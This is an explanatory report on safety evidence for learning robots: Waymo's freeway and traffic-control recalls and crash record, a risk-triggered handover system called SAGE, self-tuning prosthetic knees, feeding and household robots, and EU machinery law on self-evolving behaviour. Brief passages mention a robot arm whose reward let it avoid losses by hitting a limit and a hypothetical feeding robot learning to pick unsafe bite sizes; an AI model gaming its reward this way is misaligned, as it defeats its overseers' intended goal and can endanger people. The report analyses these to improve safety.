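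California's Department of Motor Vehicles stopped waiting for a better repair and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). One of its reasons was that a car had tried to pass police officers while they were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November, it filed a recall over the closed lanes, which according to Rivers covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no software fix ready, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

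Waymo reduced the cars' operating envelope, the range of conditions for which they are considered safe. The company loses business by doing this, but a restriction is much easier to confirm than a software repair, since anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway. A restriction is also quicker to impose. In May, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the construction zone, and the software update began four weeks later.

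The second recall of 19 November concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. In such cases, the right action can depend on an instruction the car can no longer see. A test that keeps the officer in full view would not show whether the car retains the instruction. As with the walking robots that adapt through memory, testers have to vary what happened in the preceding seconds as well as the current scene.

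In both the bus and freeway failures, a sensible rule could override a more important one. The cars left the school bus to avoid blocking it, and some entered closed freeway lanes because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Changing the priorities fixes the known conflict but may create another, so engineers need to test each new version in situations where they did not intend to change the car's behavior.

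The failures also clustered, as is likely when a whole fleet runs the same software. Seven human drivers would rarely make the same mistake at the same construction site on the same day. A fleet-wide average does not show these local clusters.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo answers its critics with its crash record, which is good. In 2025, a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

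Researchers divided the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars by the miles driven and compared the result with the rate for human drivers in the same areas. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and estimates of local traffic, then adjusted it for injury crashes that were not reported to the police. They also compared crashes by severity, from any reported injury to suspected serious injury, so that minor and serious injuries were not treated alike. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

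Waymo's later figures are at least as good. In December 2025 it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, again a reduction of about 92% (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). By September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

These results warrant caution, partly because Waymo did the analysis itself, although its crash data are public. The company also chooses where its cars drive and can withdraw them from conditions they handle badly, as it did with freeways. Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage for them is less certain than the one for injuries in general. Deaths are rarer still, and comparing them requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Even so, small differences in the choice of roads would not easily explain an 85% reduction, which is the strongest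 evidence of safety among the public for any robot in this field.

The crash record and the recalls are consistent with each other. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 80 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 400, a reduction of 80%. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had recorded 30 violations between them by January 2026. None led to a reported collision, so they would add nothing to the 80. If three of them had injured a child, the fleet would have had 83 injury crashes and the reduction would still be 79%. The average would barely change, even though one known fault kept endangering children getting off buses.

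The comparison also excludes freeways, because the human figures are for ordinary streets. Its results therefore do not lessen the concern about the closed-lane incidents, where the people at risk are road workers in the path of fast traffic.

The record is also less useful for judging an individual update, because the miles come from a long series of software versions. They are good evidence that Waymo's whole process of testing, releasing, monitoring and withdrawing software has worked well on average, but weaker evidence about the newest version. The August 2025 release introduced a new fault even though it followed tens of millions of good miles. To know whether that fault is gone, a regulator needs the number of failures per school-bus encounter since the update, which more miles on empty streets do not provide.

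### Nine rounds of retraining on a research vehicle

Waymo's engineers look for failures after they happen and decide what to change. In an August 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues want the vehicle itself to detect when it cannot handle a situation, request help and learn from that help. Their system, SAGE, combines reinforcement learning with imitation of an expert. They tested it in driving simulators, on recorded Waymo scenarios and finally on a small unmanned ground vehicle, which went through nine cycles of deployment and retraining under expert supervision.

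The vehicle's world model predicts what will happen next and how likely a safety violation is. From this the software calculates a risk score, which Hu and colleagues call "fear":

F = βc + (1 − β)σ,

where c is the predicted chance of a violation, σ is the model's uncertainty and β sets the balance between them. An expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold. The expert can be a person, a rule-based controller or a separately trained policy.

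The threshold falls when the model's recent predictions have been less accurate, so the vehicle hands control to the expert sooner. Suppose β is 0.5, the chance of a violation is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.3. On a familiar route with a threshold of 0.6, the policy would keep control. On an unfamiliar route, the threshold might drop to 0.2, and the expert would take over. The software stores the expert's actions and later trains the policy to imitate them.

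Training also treats any violation as the end of the run and applies a large penalty. This avoids the loophole in the KUKA arm's original reward, which let the arm avoid further losses by hitting a limit. Training also keeps the average risk score below a target, but individual scores can still exceed it.

SAGE's uncertainty term, σ, does not account for disagreement between its world models. It averages the spread that each model expects around its own prediction. If five models put a pedestrian at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres away, each to within 0.1 metres, σ would be 0.1 metres and indicate low uncertainty, even though the models contradict one another. Models tend to disagree in situations missing from their training data, which is a common reason for using several together. Adding the differences between their predictions to σ would correct this weakness.

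The vehicle requests help only if the model predicts danger or is uncertain. If the model wrongly predicted with high confidence that a closed lane was open, the score would stay low. Later prediction errors would lower the threshold for requesting help, but by then the vehicle would already be among the cones. A supervising expert watching the road can step in regardless of the score, which makes an experiment safer but does not show how the vehicle would perform alone.

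Hu and colleagues report that SAGE reduced safety violations across their tests while completing tasks about as well as strong existing policies. Their field trial is closer to on-robot learning than anything in Waymo's reports, although a small ground vehicle carries far less energy than a car and does not drive in freeway traffic. Nine cycles are few for judging a process that would repeat for years. Even if none of them had produced a worse policy, the chance of a harmful update could be as high as 28% per cycle, at 95% confidence. A longer trial would need to record every takeover, including those the expert began without a request from the software, because those involve dangers the vehicle failed to detect.

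## Evidence from care: prostheses, feeding robots and home assistants

Since about 2019, researchers have let powered artificial knees learn while people wear them. The wearer has to take the next step with whatever settings the software has just chosen, whereas the expert who supervised SAGE's research vehicle could take control before a mistake did any harm. The studies are small, but they describe in detail how a machine learns while attached to a person.

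### A knee that learns from its wearer

A powered knee has a motor that bends and straightens the joint. In many designs the motor imitates a spring with a damper, and its torque is

τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω.

Here θ is the knee's angle and ω is how fast it is turning. The stiffness K sets how strongly the knee pulls towards the angle θₑ, and C sets how strongly it resists fast movement. The knee bends and straightens once while the foot is on the ground and once while the leg swings forward, which makes four phases. Each phase has its own K, θₑ and C, so there are 12 settings. A prosthetist usually adjusts a few of them while watching the person walk, which can take hours.

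In 2019 Yue Wen, Jennie Si, Helen Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust all 12 control parameters of a robotic prosthetic knee while the wearer walked. According to NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites ‘Tuning’ of Robotic Prosthetics*, two people, one with an amputation, tested the method on a treadmill. The knee reached its target movement after an average of 300 strides, or about 10 minutes. The target was the typical knee movement of people without an amputation, and the researchers did not consider what the wearers preferred.

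Si had wondered whether wearers could fall in some trials so that the algorithm could learn from it. Huang rejected the idea as unsafe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Helps Amputees Walk With a Robotic Knee*, and the team kept the algorithm away from settings likely to cause a fall. This was the right decision, but it left the algorithm with little or no data on falls, the most important accident. The engineers who protected the Franka arm could deliberately steer it into failures, which nobody should do with a prosthetic leg someone is wearing.

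Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, made the tuning faster. Every four strides, their software compares each phase with the target and calculates a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

cost = (p/8)² + ½(d/24)² + a small penalty for large adjustments.

Here p is the error in the knee's peak angle, in degrees, and d is the error in the length of the phase, in percentage points. At the end of tuning, the researchers accepted errors of up to 1.5 degrees and 3 points. Errors at both limits give a penalty of 0.043, while an angle error of 12 degrees gives 2.25, about 50 times as much.

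Twelve degrees was also the safety bound. The starting settings were random, but the experimenter first checked, by watching or asking, that the wearer could walk with them without holding the handrail. If the angle error later exceeded the bound, the software restored those settings. This reset resembles a fallback controller, but it acts only after the bad strides have happened. It could also miss a single bad stride if the software applies the bound to the same four-stride average it uses for tuning. For example, one stride with an error of 40 degrees and three with no error average 10 degrees, which would not trigger a reset.

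Four men took part, including two with amputations, who were 59 and 63. Training the tuning policy beforehand on a man's earlier data reduced the number of adjustments from between 94 and 126 to about 40 for one man without an amputation, and from 53 to 28 for one with an amputation.

### A commercial knee on a short walkway

*Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, November 2026) applied the method to a knee already on sale, Össur's Power Knee. The manufacturer's controller still drives the motor, and the researchers' software can change only the four settings that the manufacturer provides for prosthetists, such as how far the knee bends as the leg swings. Each setting runs from 0 to 1 and can move by at most 0.15 at a time, so crossing the full range takes at least seven adjustments.

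The four numbers do not change after tuning ends. A prosthetist can read and understand them and restore the previous ones, which makes this form of learning much easier to inspect than a retrained neural network.

The reward is minus the sum of four squared errors in the knee's movement, minus 0.3 times the sum of the squared adjustments. The errors are scaled so that, for example, an error of 20 degrees in the largest bend during the swing counts as 1. The tuning policy came from 150 random adjustments on one man walking on a treadmill, and it could retrain on the new wearer's data after every 12 adjustments.

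Three men without amputations, aged 21 to 33, wore the prosthetic knee on an adapter. They walked at their own pace on a 5-metre walkway, with many stops and turns, in an overhead safety harness. One of them did a second trial with a different target. All four trials succeeded within 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. Three of the trials ended before the policy had retrained, so its weights never changed. In the fourth, the policy retrained once, and the evidence that this improved it comes from six adjustments.

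Nobody fell, the harness never caught anyone, and the paper mentions no dropouts. However, one man stumbled in both of his trials, early in the tuning. Each time, the knee's movement recovered by the next adjustment, which Liu and colleagues interpret as robustness. Two stumbles in about ten minutes of walking would still worry a clinician with a frail patient. The men did not walk for a similar time with fixed settings, so the unfamiliar adapter, rather than the settings, may have caused the stumbles. If the settings did cause them, limiting each setting is not enough to prevent stumbles, because every value was within the manufacturer's range.

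Four trials without a fall are also compatible with a chance of falling as high as 53% per tuning, at 95% confidence.

### Practising on a recording of the wearer

A powered leg with both a knee and an ankle has too many settings to try out on a person. In *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, Le, Posh and colleagues (2026) used a leg whose stiffness, damping and target angle change continuously while the foot is on the ground. A curve with four coefficients describes each of these three quantities at each joint, giving 24 coefficients. Le and colleagues estimate that finding good values on the leg itself would take 15 to 26 hours of walking per person.

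In their method, the wearer walks for three minutes with standard settings. A simulator then replays the recorded hip movement and the forces from the ground, and calculates how the knee and ankle would have moved with other settings. Reinforcement learning runs in this simulator for 16 to 29 hours. Finally, a prosthetist tries the three to five best results on the wearer, which takes about three minutes in total.

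Three people with above-knee amputations tested the method on a treadmill at 0.8 metres per second. The simulator ranked over 5,000 candidates for each person, and the one that worked best on the real leg was always among the simulator's top five. The score for resembling typical leg movement was 42 to 59% higher than with the standard settings.

Le and colleagues also let the software learn directly on the leg. Performance got worse for two of the three people when the software started from the standard settings, but learning was stable when it started from the settings found in simulation. Three people are too few to estimate how often direct learning fails, but this result favours simulating first and giving the wearer a few fixed candidate settings.

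The simulator assumes that the wearer's hip moves as it did in the recording even when the knee behaves differently. Le and colleagues checked this for level walking at one speed. The recording may not represent how the wearer moves on stairs or after weeks of practice with the new settings.

Some developers of exoskeletons, powered frames that assist the wearer's own limbs, avoid learning on people. Le and colleagues cite controllers for assistive devices that trained entirely on simulated muscles and skeletons and then worked on people without further training. These policies are frozen, and a single controller serves every wearer. Other groups have searched for the best exoskeleton settings while someone walks. This has reduced the energy people use to walk, but Li and colleagues note that the searches involved at most four settings and people without disabilities. According to Liu and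 colleagues, settings found by similar searches have not outperformed standard ones for people with prostheses.

| Study | People with amputations | People without | Where they walked | Where the software learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC State, 2019 | 1 | 1 | Treadmill | On the wearer |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 2 | Treadmill, ramp, level floor | On recorded data and on the wearer |
| Le and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | 0 | Treadmill | In simulation, with direct learning for comparison |
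| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 0 | 3 | 5-metre walkway | On another man's data, and on the wearer in one trial |

At most six people with amputations took part in these four studies, and none of them used the commercial knee.

The time saved by automatic tuning depends on the method it replaces. Liu and colleagues cite an older procedure that took up to five hours to adjust 24 settings by hand, while Le and colleagues put recent manual tuning at about 20 minutes. Reznick, Best and Gregg (2025), in *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*, gave a prosthetist an interface with a few meaningful controls to adjust using experience and the wearer's comments. They tested it with one person. A clinic with such a tool would gain less from automatic tuning and would keep a professional involved in every change.

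### When the person adapts too

The wearer also learns while the software is learning. Le and colleagues note that people with above-knee amputations change their hip effort, trunk lean and step length when the alignment of the knee changes. If walking improves after an adjustment, the adjustment may have helped or the person may have had more practice. The software can't distinguish between these causes, so it attributes the improvement to the adjustment.

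A comparison group that walks for just as long with fixed settings would help separate the effect of tuning from that of practice. If the knee's angle error fell from 10 to 4 degrees during tuning, but also fell from 10 to 7 degrees in the comparison group, practice would explain half of the improvement.

The target can also become wrong as the person changes. In *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, Fylstra, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined automatic tuning with visual feedback that encouraged wearers to walk differently. When wearers responded by standing longer on the prosthesis, the original target no longer fitted. The researchers lengthened the target's standing phase by 2% after each two-minute bout in which tuning did not succeed.

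Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, replaced the fixed target with the movement of the wearer's other knee. They tested this in simulation and with two people without amputations. The target then follows the wearer automatically, including any problems in how they walk. If the wearer limps because the other knee is sore, the prosthesis would learn the limp, and the wearer might then adapt to the limping prosthesis.

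For the same reason, freezing a policy does not keep the whole system constant. The wearer still gains weight, grows stronger or gets tired, and Liu and colleagues expect that settings may need to change again. Results from testing a prosthetic knee and its wearer in January may no longer hold for that person in June, even if the knee's policy weights and settings are unchanged.

### Comfort, consent and health

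In the second trial on the commercial knee, the target required less bending during the swing. Tuning took only eight adjustments, but the man's swing became much more variable. Liu and colleagues suggest that he may have felt his toes were too close to the floor. The trial still met the study's criteria for success, which were based on knee angles the experimenters had chosen and did not include clinical benefit or the wearer's preference.

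Huang's group has tried letting wearers rate their walking with a button or other simple controls, but she told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that this hadn't worked well. Even a reliable rating would reflect only what the wearer likes. A wearer might prefer a stiff knee that feels secure but strains the hip over the years. To show a health benefit, researchers would have to measure outcomes such as falls, pain and how far people walk in daily life.

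The safety checks in these experiments also relied on people who could report problems. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants practised until they could walk comfortably without the handrail, and they could tell the experimenter if the starting settings felt wrong. A person with dementia or a severe stroke may be unable to report a problem or to understand that the device is trying out new settings. For such users, a safer design would learn elsewhere and change its settings only when a clinician is present.

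### Learning to feed someone

A feeding robot can do much of its learning away from the person, while it picks up food with a fork and before it brings the food to the mouth. A failed attempt at this stage usually just leaves the food on the plate. The best way to pick food up varies, because a slice of banana slides off a fork that would hold a piece of carrot. The robot could choose among a few methods, such as pushing the fork in straight or at an angle, and earn a reward of 1 if the food stays on. Over many attempts, it would come to favour the method that works for similar-looking food. This simple form of reinforcement learning, in which each choice earns an immediate reward, is called a *contextual bandit*.

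Mistakes near the face are much more serious, because the person may cough, turn away or close their mouth. Designers could let the robot learn how to pick up food but not let it change its movement towards the mouth, its force limit or its rules for withdrawing. Even then, a robot rewarded only for keeping food on the fork could learn to choose pieces that are hard to swallow, because large pieces may be easier to pick up. It would need a separate limit on bite size.

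Small trials reveal little about choking. If ten people each eat one meal of 30 mouthfuls without choking, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above 1% per mouthful. At three meals a day, a 1% rate would mean almost one choking incident per person per day. Showing that the robot causes fewer than one incident per person per year would take about 100,000 mouthfuls without choking. A hundred users would eat that many in 11 days, so the test is feasible, but not with a handful of volunteers. People with swallowing difficulties also choke when a human feeds them, so a fair trial would have to measure that rate too.

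### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Household chores involve less contact with people, and the largest recent test of them had many more trials than the prosthesis studies. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure sent its humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never entered, to put away toys, fold towels and make beds. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. A comparison model succeeded in 9%. It ran on the same hardware and had the same training on the three chores, but not the earlier training on Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour.

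According to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot earned no credit for partly finishing a task, so it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robots had practised the chores elsewhere, and their weights stayed the same in all 30 homes. The trials therefore measure how well a frozen policy works with new rooms and objects, and provide no evidence about a robot that keeps learning in someone's home.

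As with the espresso-making robots, the success rate does not separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. Suppose people had to step in to prevent an injury in five of the 183 failed trials. A household that asked for three chores a day would need someone to step in for that reason about every four weeks. The robot could also cause some harm during a successful trial, such as knocking over a lamp.

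The robots corrected some of their own mistakes, for example by stepping back to try again or walking around to the other side of the bed. This is useful in an empty room, but a person with poor balance might be standing where the robot steps back. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video of the work, so outsiders could count some near misses.

Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company Figure says general humanoid robotics is still unsolved. A rival, 1X, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, which will have only basic autonomy at first. Owners will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. Remote supervision may help the robot finish a chore, but it offers little protection when no expert is scheduled, and an expert who is watching may react too late if the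 connection is slow.

### Care facilities and long-term use

Salvador cites a 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots for older people, covering emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. An improvement in mood from a companion robot is not evidence about robots that lift people. Salvador's summary also gives no separate results for robots that keep learning.

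Long-term evidence on learning robots in care is missing. The prosthesis experiments measured only minutes of walking. Liu and colleagues tuned each condition only once, so they do not know whether tuning on another day would produce the same settings. In 2019 Huang said wearers might one day use automatic tuning outside the clinic, but that it needed more testing because errors could cause stumbles and falls. Seven years later, participants in her group's newest study still wore a harness. The revision of ISO 13482, the safety standard for care robots, proposes no test methods that would fill this gap, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026).

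Longer trials are possible. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised study, published in 2026, in which people took home three types of microprocessor-controlled knee. Researchers could use the same design to compare a knee that tunes itself with an identical knee on fixed settings, without telling wearers which one they have. If 100 people wore the self-tuning knee for three months without a serious fall, the 3/n rule would exclude rates above about one serious fall per wearer every eight years. The knee should also record when its settings change, so that researchers can check whether stumbles become more common in the hours after each change.

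## What machinery law and robot standards require

A company that sells robots in the European Union must show they are safe before anyone uses them, so it cannot wait for months of records from people's homes. From 20 January 2027, the main rules will be in the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory robots and many service robots, but not ordinary road vehicles or machines built specially for temporary use in research laboratories. Where a more specific EU law covers a risk, as medical-device law does for many care devices, that law applies instead.

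### Rules for control systems that learn

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. For a machine whose behaviour is meant to evolve, the assessment must include later hazards foreseeable at the time of sale. A company selling a robot arm that keeps learning must therefore work out beforehand what the arm might learn. The duty does not cover hazards that nobody could have foreseen, although these are a main concern with learning robots.

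Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's Annex III contains the requirements for control systems. Five of them matter most for learning.

| Requirement | Machines covered |
|---|---|
| The machine takes no action beyond its defined task and movement space | Those with self-evolving behaviour |
| Software-based safety systems record data on their safety decisions, and the data are kept for one year | Those with self-evolving behaviour |
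| People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Those with self-evolving behaviour |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning | All |
| A log of interventions and of safety software versions covers the five years after each upload | All |

The rule against dangerous changes affects learning robots most. It allows learning, since it covers only changes that "could lead to hazardous situations". But if a policy controls the motors directly, almost any change to its weights could be hazardous. In practice, the rule therefore pushes manufacturers towards runtime assurance, with limits that the learning software cannot alter.

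The limit on task and movement space is easier to apply to movement than to the task. A fixed position limit can keep an arm inside its cell, but no simple check can confirm that a robot meant to pack shoes is still doing so.

The records will be of limited use to accident investigators. They cover the decisions of safety systems, such as why a monitor stopped the arm, and the version log covers safety software that someone uploaded. Neither requirement clearly covers the weights that a task policy learned on the day of an accident, so a careful manufacturer would save those as well. The Regulation also restricts the records to proving compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for its request, and does not require anyone to calculate a near-miss rate from them.

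There is also a general exception for objectives that the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet fully. The machine must then come as close to them as possible. Assessors will have to decide how far manufacturers can rely on this exception in a field where the state of the art changes every few months.

### When an outside assessor is needed

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but for the categories in Part A of Annex I they must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. Two of these categories concern learning systems. One covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in.

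A safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near, is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury. A policy that only folds laundry does not need assessment by a notified body under these entries, even if it retrains every night. When the entry for built-in systems applies, the assessor examines only the learning safety system, not the whole machine. A manufacturer that buys a certified safety component does not need another certificate just for building it in.

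Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, lists the three procedures a manufacturer can choose from:

- **Type examination:** the notified body examines a specimen, and the manufacturer then ensures that every machine it produces matches the specimen.
- **Full quality assurance:** the notified body assesses the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products.
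- **Unit verification:** the notified body examines each machine individually.

Type examination and unit verification suit machines that do not change after approval. A safety system that retrains may differ from the approved version after its first shift. Full quality assurance seems to suit such systems better, because the assessor could examine how the manufacturer limits and tests learning, but the assessment would still depend on how well those tests predict later behaviour.

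Products listed in Part A need a notified body even if they follow a technical standard, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Machines with valid certificates under the old directive must also meet the new AI requirements where these apply, but a supplementary certificate can cover just the new points.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

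The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could be read to cover only systems that can keep learning after sale, or to include frozen policies as well, because their behaviour came from training.

The best argument for the narrow reading is the wording. The Part A entries require both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats as separate properties. If every trained network counted as self-evolving, the second condition would add nothing. Recital 55, in the Regulation's explanatory introduction, also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving". Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a guide from Austria's metal technology industry, cites this recital to conclude that fully trained AI falls outside the entries. The drafting history gives some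 support too, since *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) refers to discussions during the law's negotiation about limiting the scope to products with evolving behaviour.

Supporters of the broad reading can point to recital 54, which justifies outside assessment by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network can depend just as much on its training data and be just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. The second half of the exclusion in recital 55 describes software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Nobody programmed a trained network's decisions in the ordinary sense, so it may not qualify for the exclusion even if it can no longer learn. The testing company Intertek (2025) concludes that the entries cover frozen models, including those trained by reinforcement learning, but it sells AI assessments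 and would gain business from this reading.

Gorenflos López notes that there can be many gradations between software that cannot learn and software that can. Comparing the three kinds of adaptation shows where the readings differ for a system with a safety function.

| Learned safety system | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network without a memory | These entries do not apply | Notified body |
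| Fixed-weight adaptation | Unclear, because the behaviour changes but the weights do not | Notified body |
| On-robot learning | Notified body | Notified body |
| Fleet learning | Notified body, unless each version counts as a separate frozen system | Notified body |

The learned monitor on the Pohang motor line detected people near the arms, and its weights apparently stayed the same during the production run. If Neuromeka sold the line in Europe with the monitor built in, the company could do its own assessment of the monitor under the narrow reading but would need a notified body under the broad one. Under either reading, it would have to meet the safety requirements in Annex III.

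The difference is smaller for a monitor sold on its own. Devices that detect people are also in Part B of Annex I, where a manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards (European standards the Commission has officially listed for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standards for AI are available yet under the Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. The seller of a learned detector would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading.

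The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad reading fits the stated reasons better. Under the narrow reading, manufacturers would also benefit from freezing their safety systems. Freezing makes testing easier, but a frozen policy with a long memory can still behave differently after a fall, as Liu and colleagues' two-legged robot did. A clearer rule would depend on whether the system's response to the same scene can change after the assessment, whichever part of the software causes the change.

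### A guide without its AI chapter

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could settle the matter in practice. In November 2025 a subgroup of 41 members was working on AI-powered safety functions, according to the Machinery Experts Group's slides, *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025). Three teams were each due to produce a draft by 12 January 2026.

The expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, eleven weeks before the Regulation applies. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that they cover protection against tampering, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The tampering chapter explains the parts of section 1.2.1 on outside influences and the five-year log, but not the rules for machines that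 learn.

The European Commission confirmed at the April meeting that even a finished chapter would not be legally binding. When the group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text. Courts would also follow the legal text on "self-evolving behaviour".

Industry groups had used the uncertainty to ask for more time. Their *Joint industry position* listed the meaning of the two Part A entries among their main concerns. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the signatories, representing makers of construction, machine-tool, garden and materials-handling equipment, wanted the AI provisions delayed by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected that Annex I was clear and that notified bodies could gain accreditation without harmonised standards, for example by showing that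 their staff were competent and demonstrating their methods on test models. In 2026 the industry groups dropped the request without giving a reason.

The unions' point about accreditation is a good answer to the claim that assessment has to wait for standards. Their claim that Annex I is clear is less convincing, because a testing company and an industry association draw opposite conclusions from it.

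### The 2026 change to the AI Act

A second EU law, the AI Act, sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law for that product requires an outside assessment. A manufacturer of such a machine would have had to meet the technical requirements of both laws.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers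 can use those written for the AI Act.

For just over 18 months, learning machines may therefore have to meet only the AI requirements already in the Machinery Regulation. This gap would exist even without the move, because the same law postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products by a year, to the same date in August 2028.

The replacement rules will not end the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour", because they will cover only high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, a frozen safety network needs no outside assessment and so is not high-risk. That reading would exempt it from the new requirements as well as from assessment by a notified body.

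The new law also clarifies what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system intended only to optimise performance does not perform a safety function, but a component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people. Manufacturers therefore cannot rely on the label "performance optimisation" alone.

Industry groups argued mainly that two sets of rules for one machine cost money without making it safer. VDMA's Hartmut Rauen warned of "burdensome double regulation" in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, argued that machinery makers already face strict safety law and that the cost would hurt smaller firms most, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket",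 according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

In a position paper during the negotiations, VDMA said it would rather keep the original AI Act than accept a halfway solution that might cause more confusion. It also opposed adding wording about new health and safety requirements, pointing to those already in the Machinery Regulation. The final law made the move VDMA wanted but added an obligation to write new requirements.

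According to Bracy, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the changes removed critical AI systems from the rules and that the Commission's later acts could weaken existing safeguards. Workers have a similar interest because they stand closest to the machines. ETUC, in an earlier statement against a delay, called assessment by a notified body crucial where AI performs a safety function. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that lawmakers received the machinery amendment at short notice and that it was long contentious.

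Industry reasonably objects to overlapping rules, since one assessment could cover the same risks. Protection could fall, depending on requirements the Commission has not yet written. The law requires the Commission to keep a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and Parliament or the Council can block the text within two months. EUROGIP concludes that the law is meant to reorganise the obligations, but that its real effect depends on what the Commission adopts.

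### An arm that learns how hard to push

Suppose a factory arm presses plugs into sockets. Its policy keeps learning how much force each type of plug needs, usually between 10 and 40 newtons. A separate unit with fixed software stops the arm if the force exceeds 60 newtons or the speed exceeds 0.25 metres per second. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates requirements in the Machinery Regulation.

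The policy needs no notified body on either reading of "self-evolving behaviour", because its purpose is to make good connections and the unit is what protects people. The unit does not learn, so the Part A entries do not cover it. If its manufacturer sells it separately as a logic unit for safety functions, it belongs in Part B, and the manufacturer can avoid using a notified body by following suitable harmonised standards. An outside organisation may therefore never examine the part of the robot that learns.

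The manufacturer still has to meet section 1.2.1:

1. **Movement space.** The unit limits speed and force but not position, so it would let the arm reach slowly into the aisle. The manufacturer has to add a position limit that the policy cannot change.
2. **Changes while learning.** The training software must have no way to alter the 60-newton limit. Operators must not be able to raise it to a dangerous level either.
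3. **Hazards below the limit.** If the policy learns to press at 55 newtons, a brittle socket might crack and throw a splinter, and the unit would not react. The manufacturer needs a lower limit or a screen.
4. **Records.** The unit records why it stopped the arm, and the data are kept for a year. Saving each version of the policy's weights would help explain the stops.
5. **Correction.** A technician must be able to make the arm safe at any time, for example by stopping the learning and restoring the released weights.

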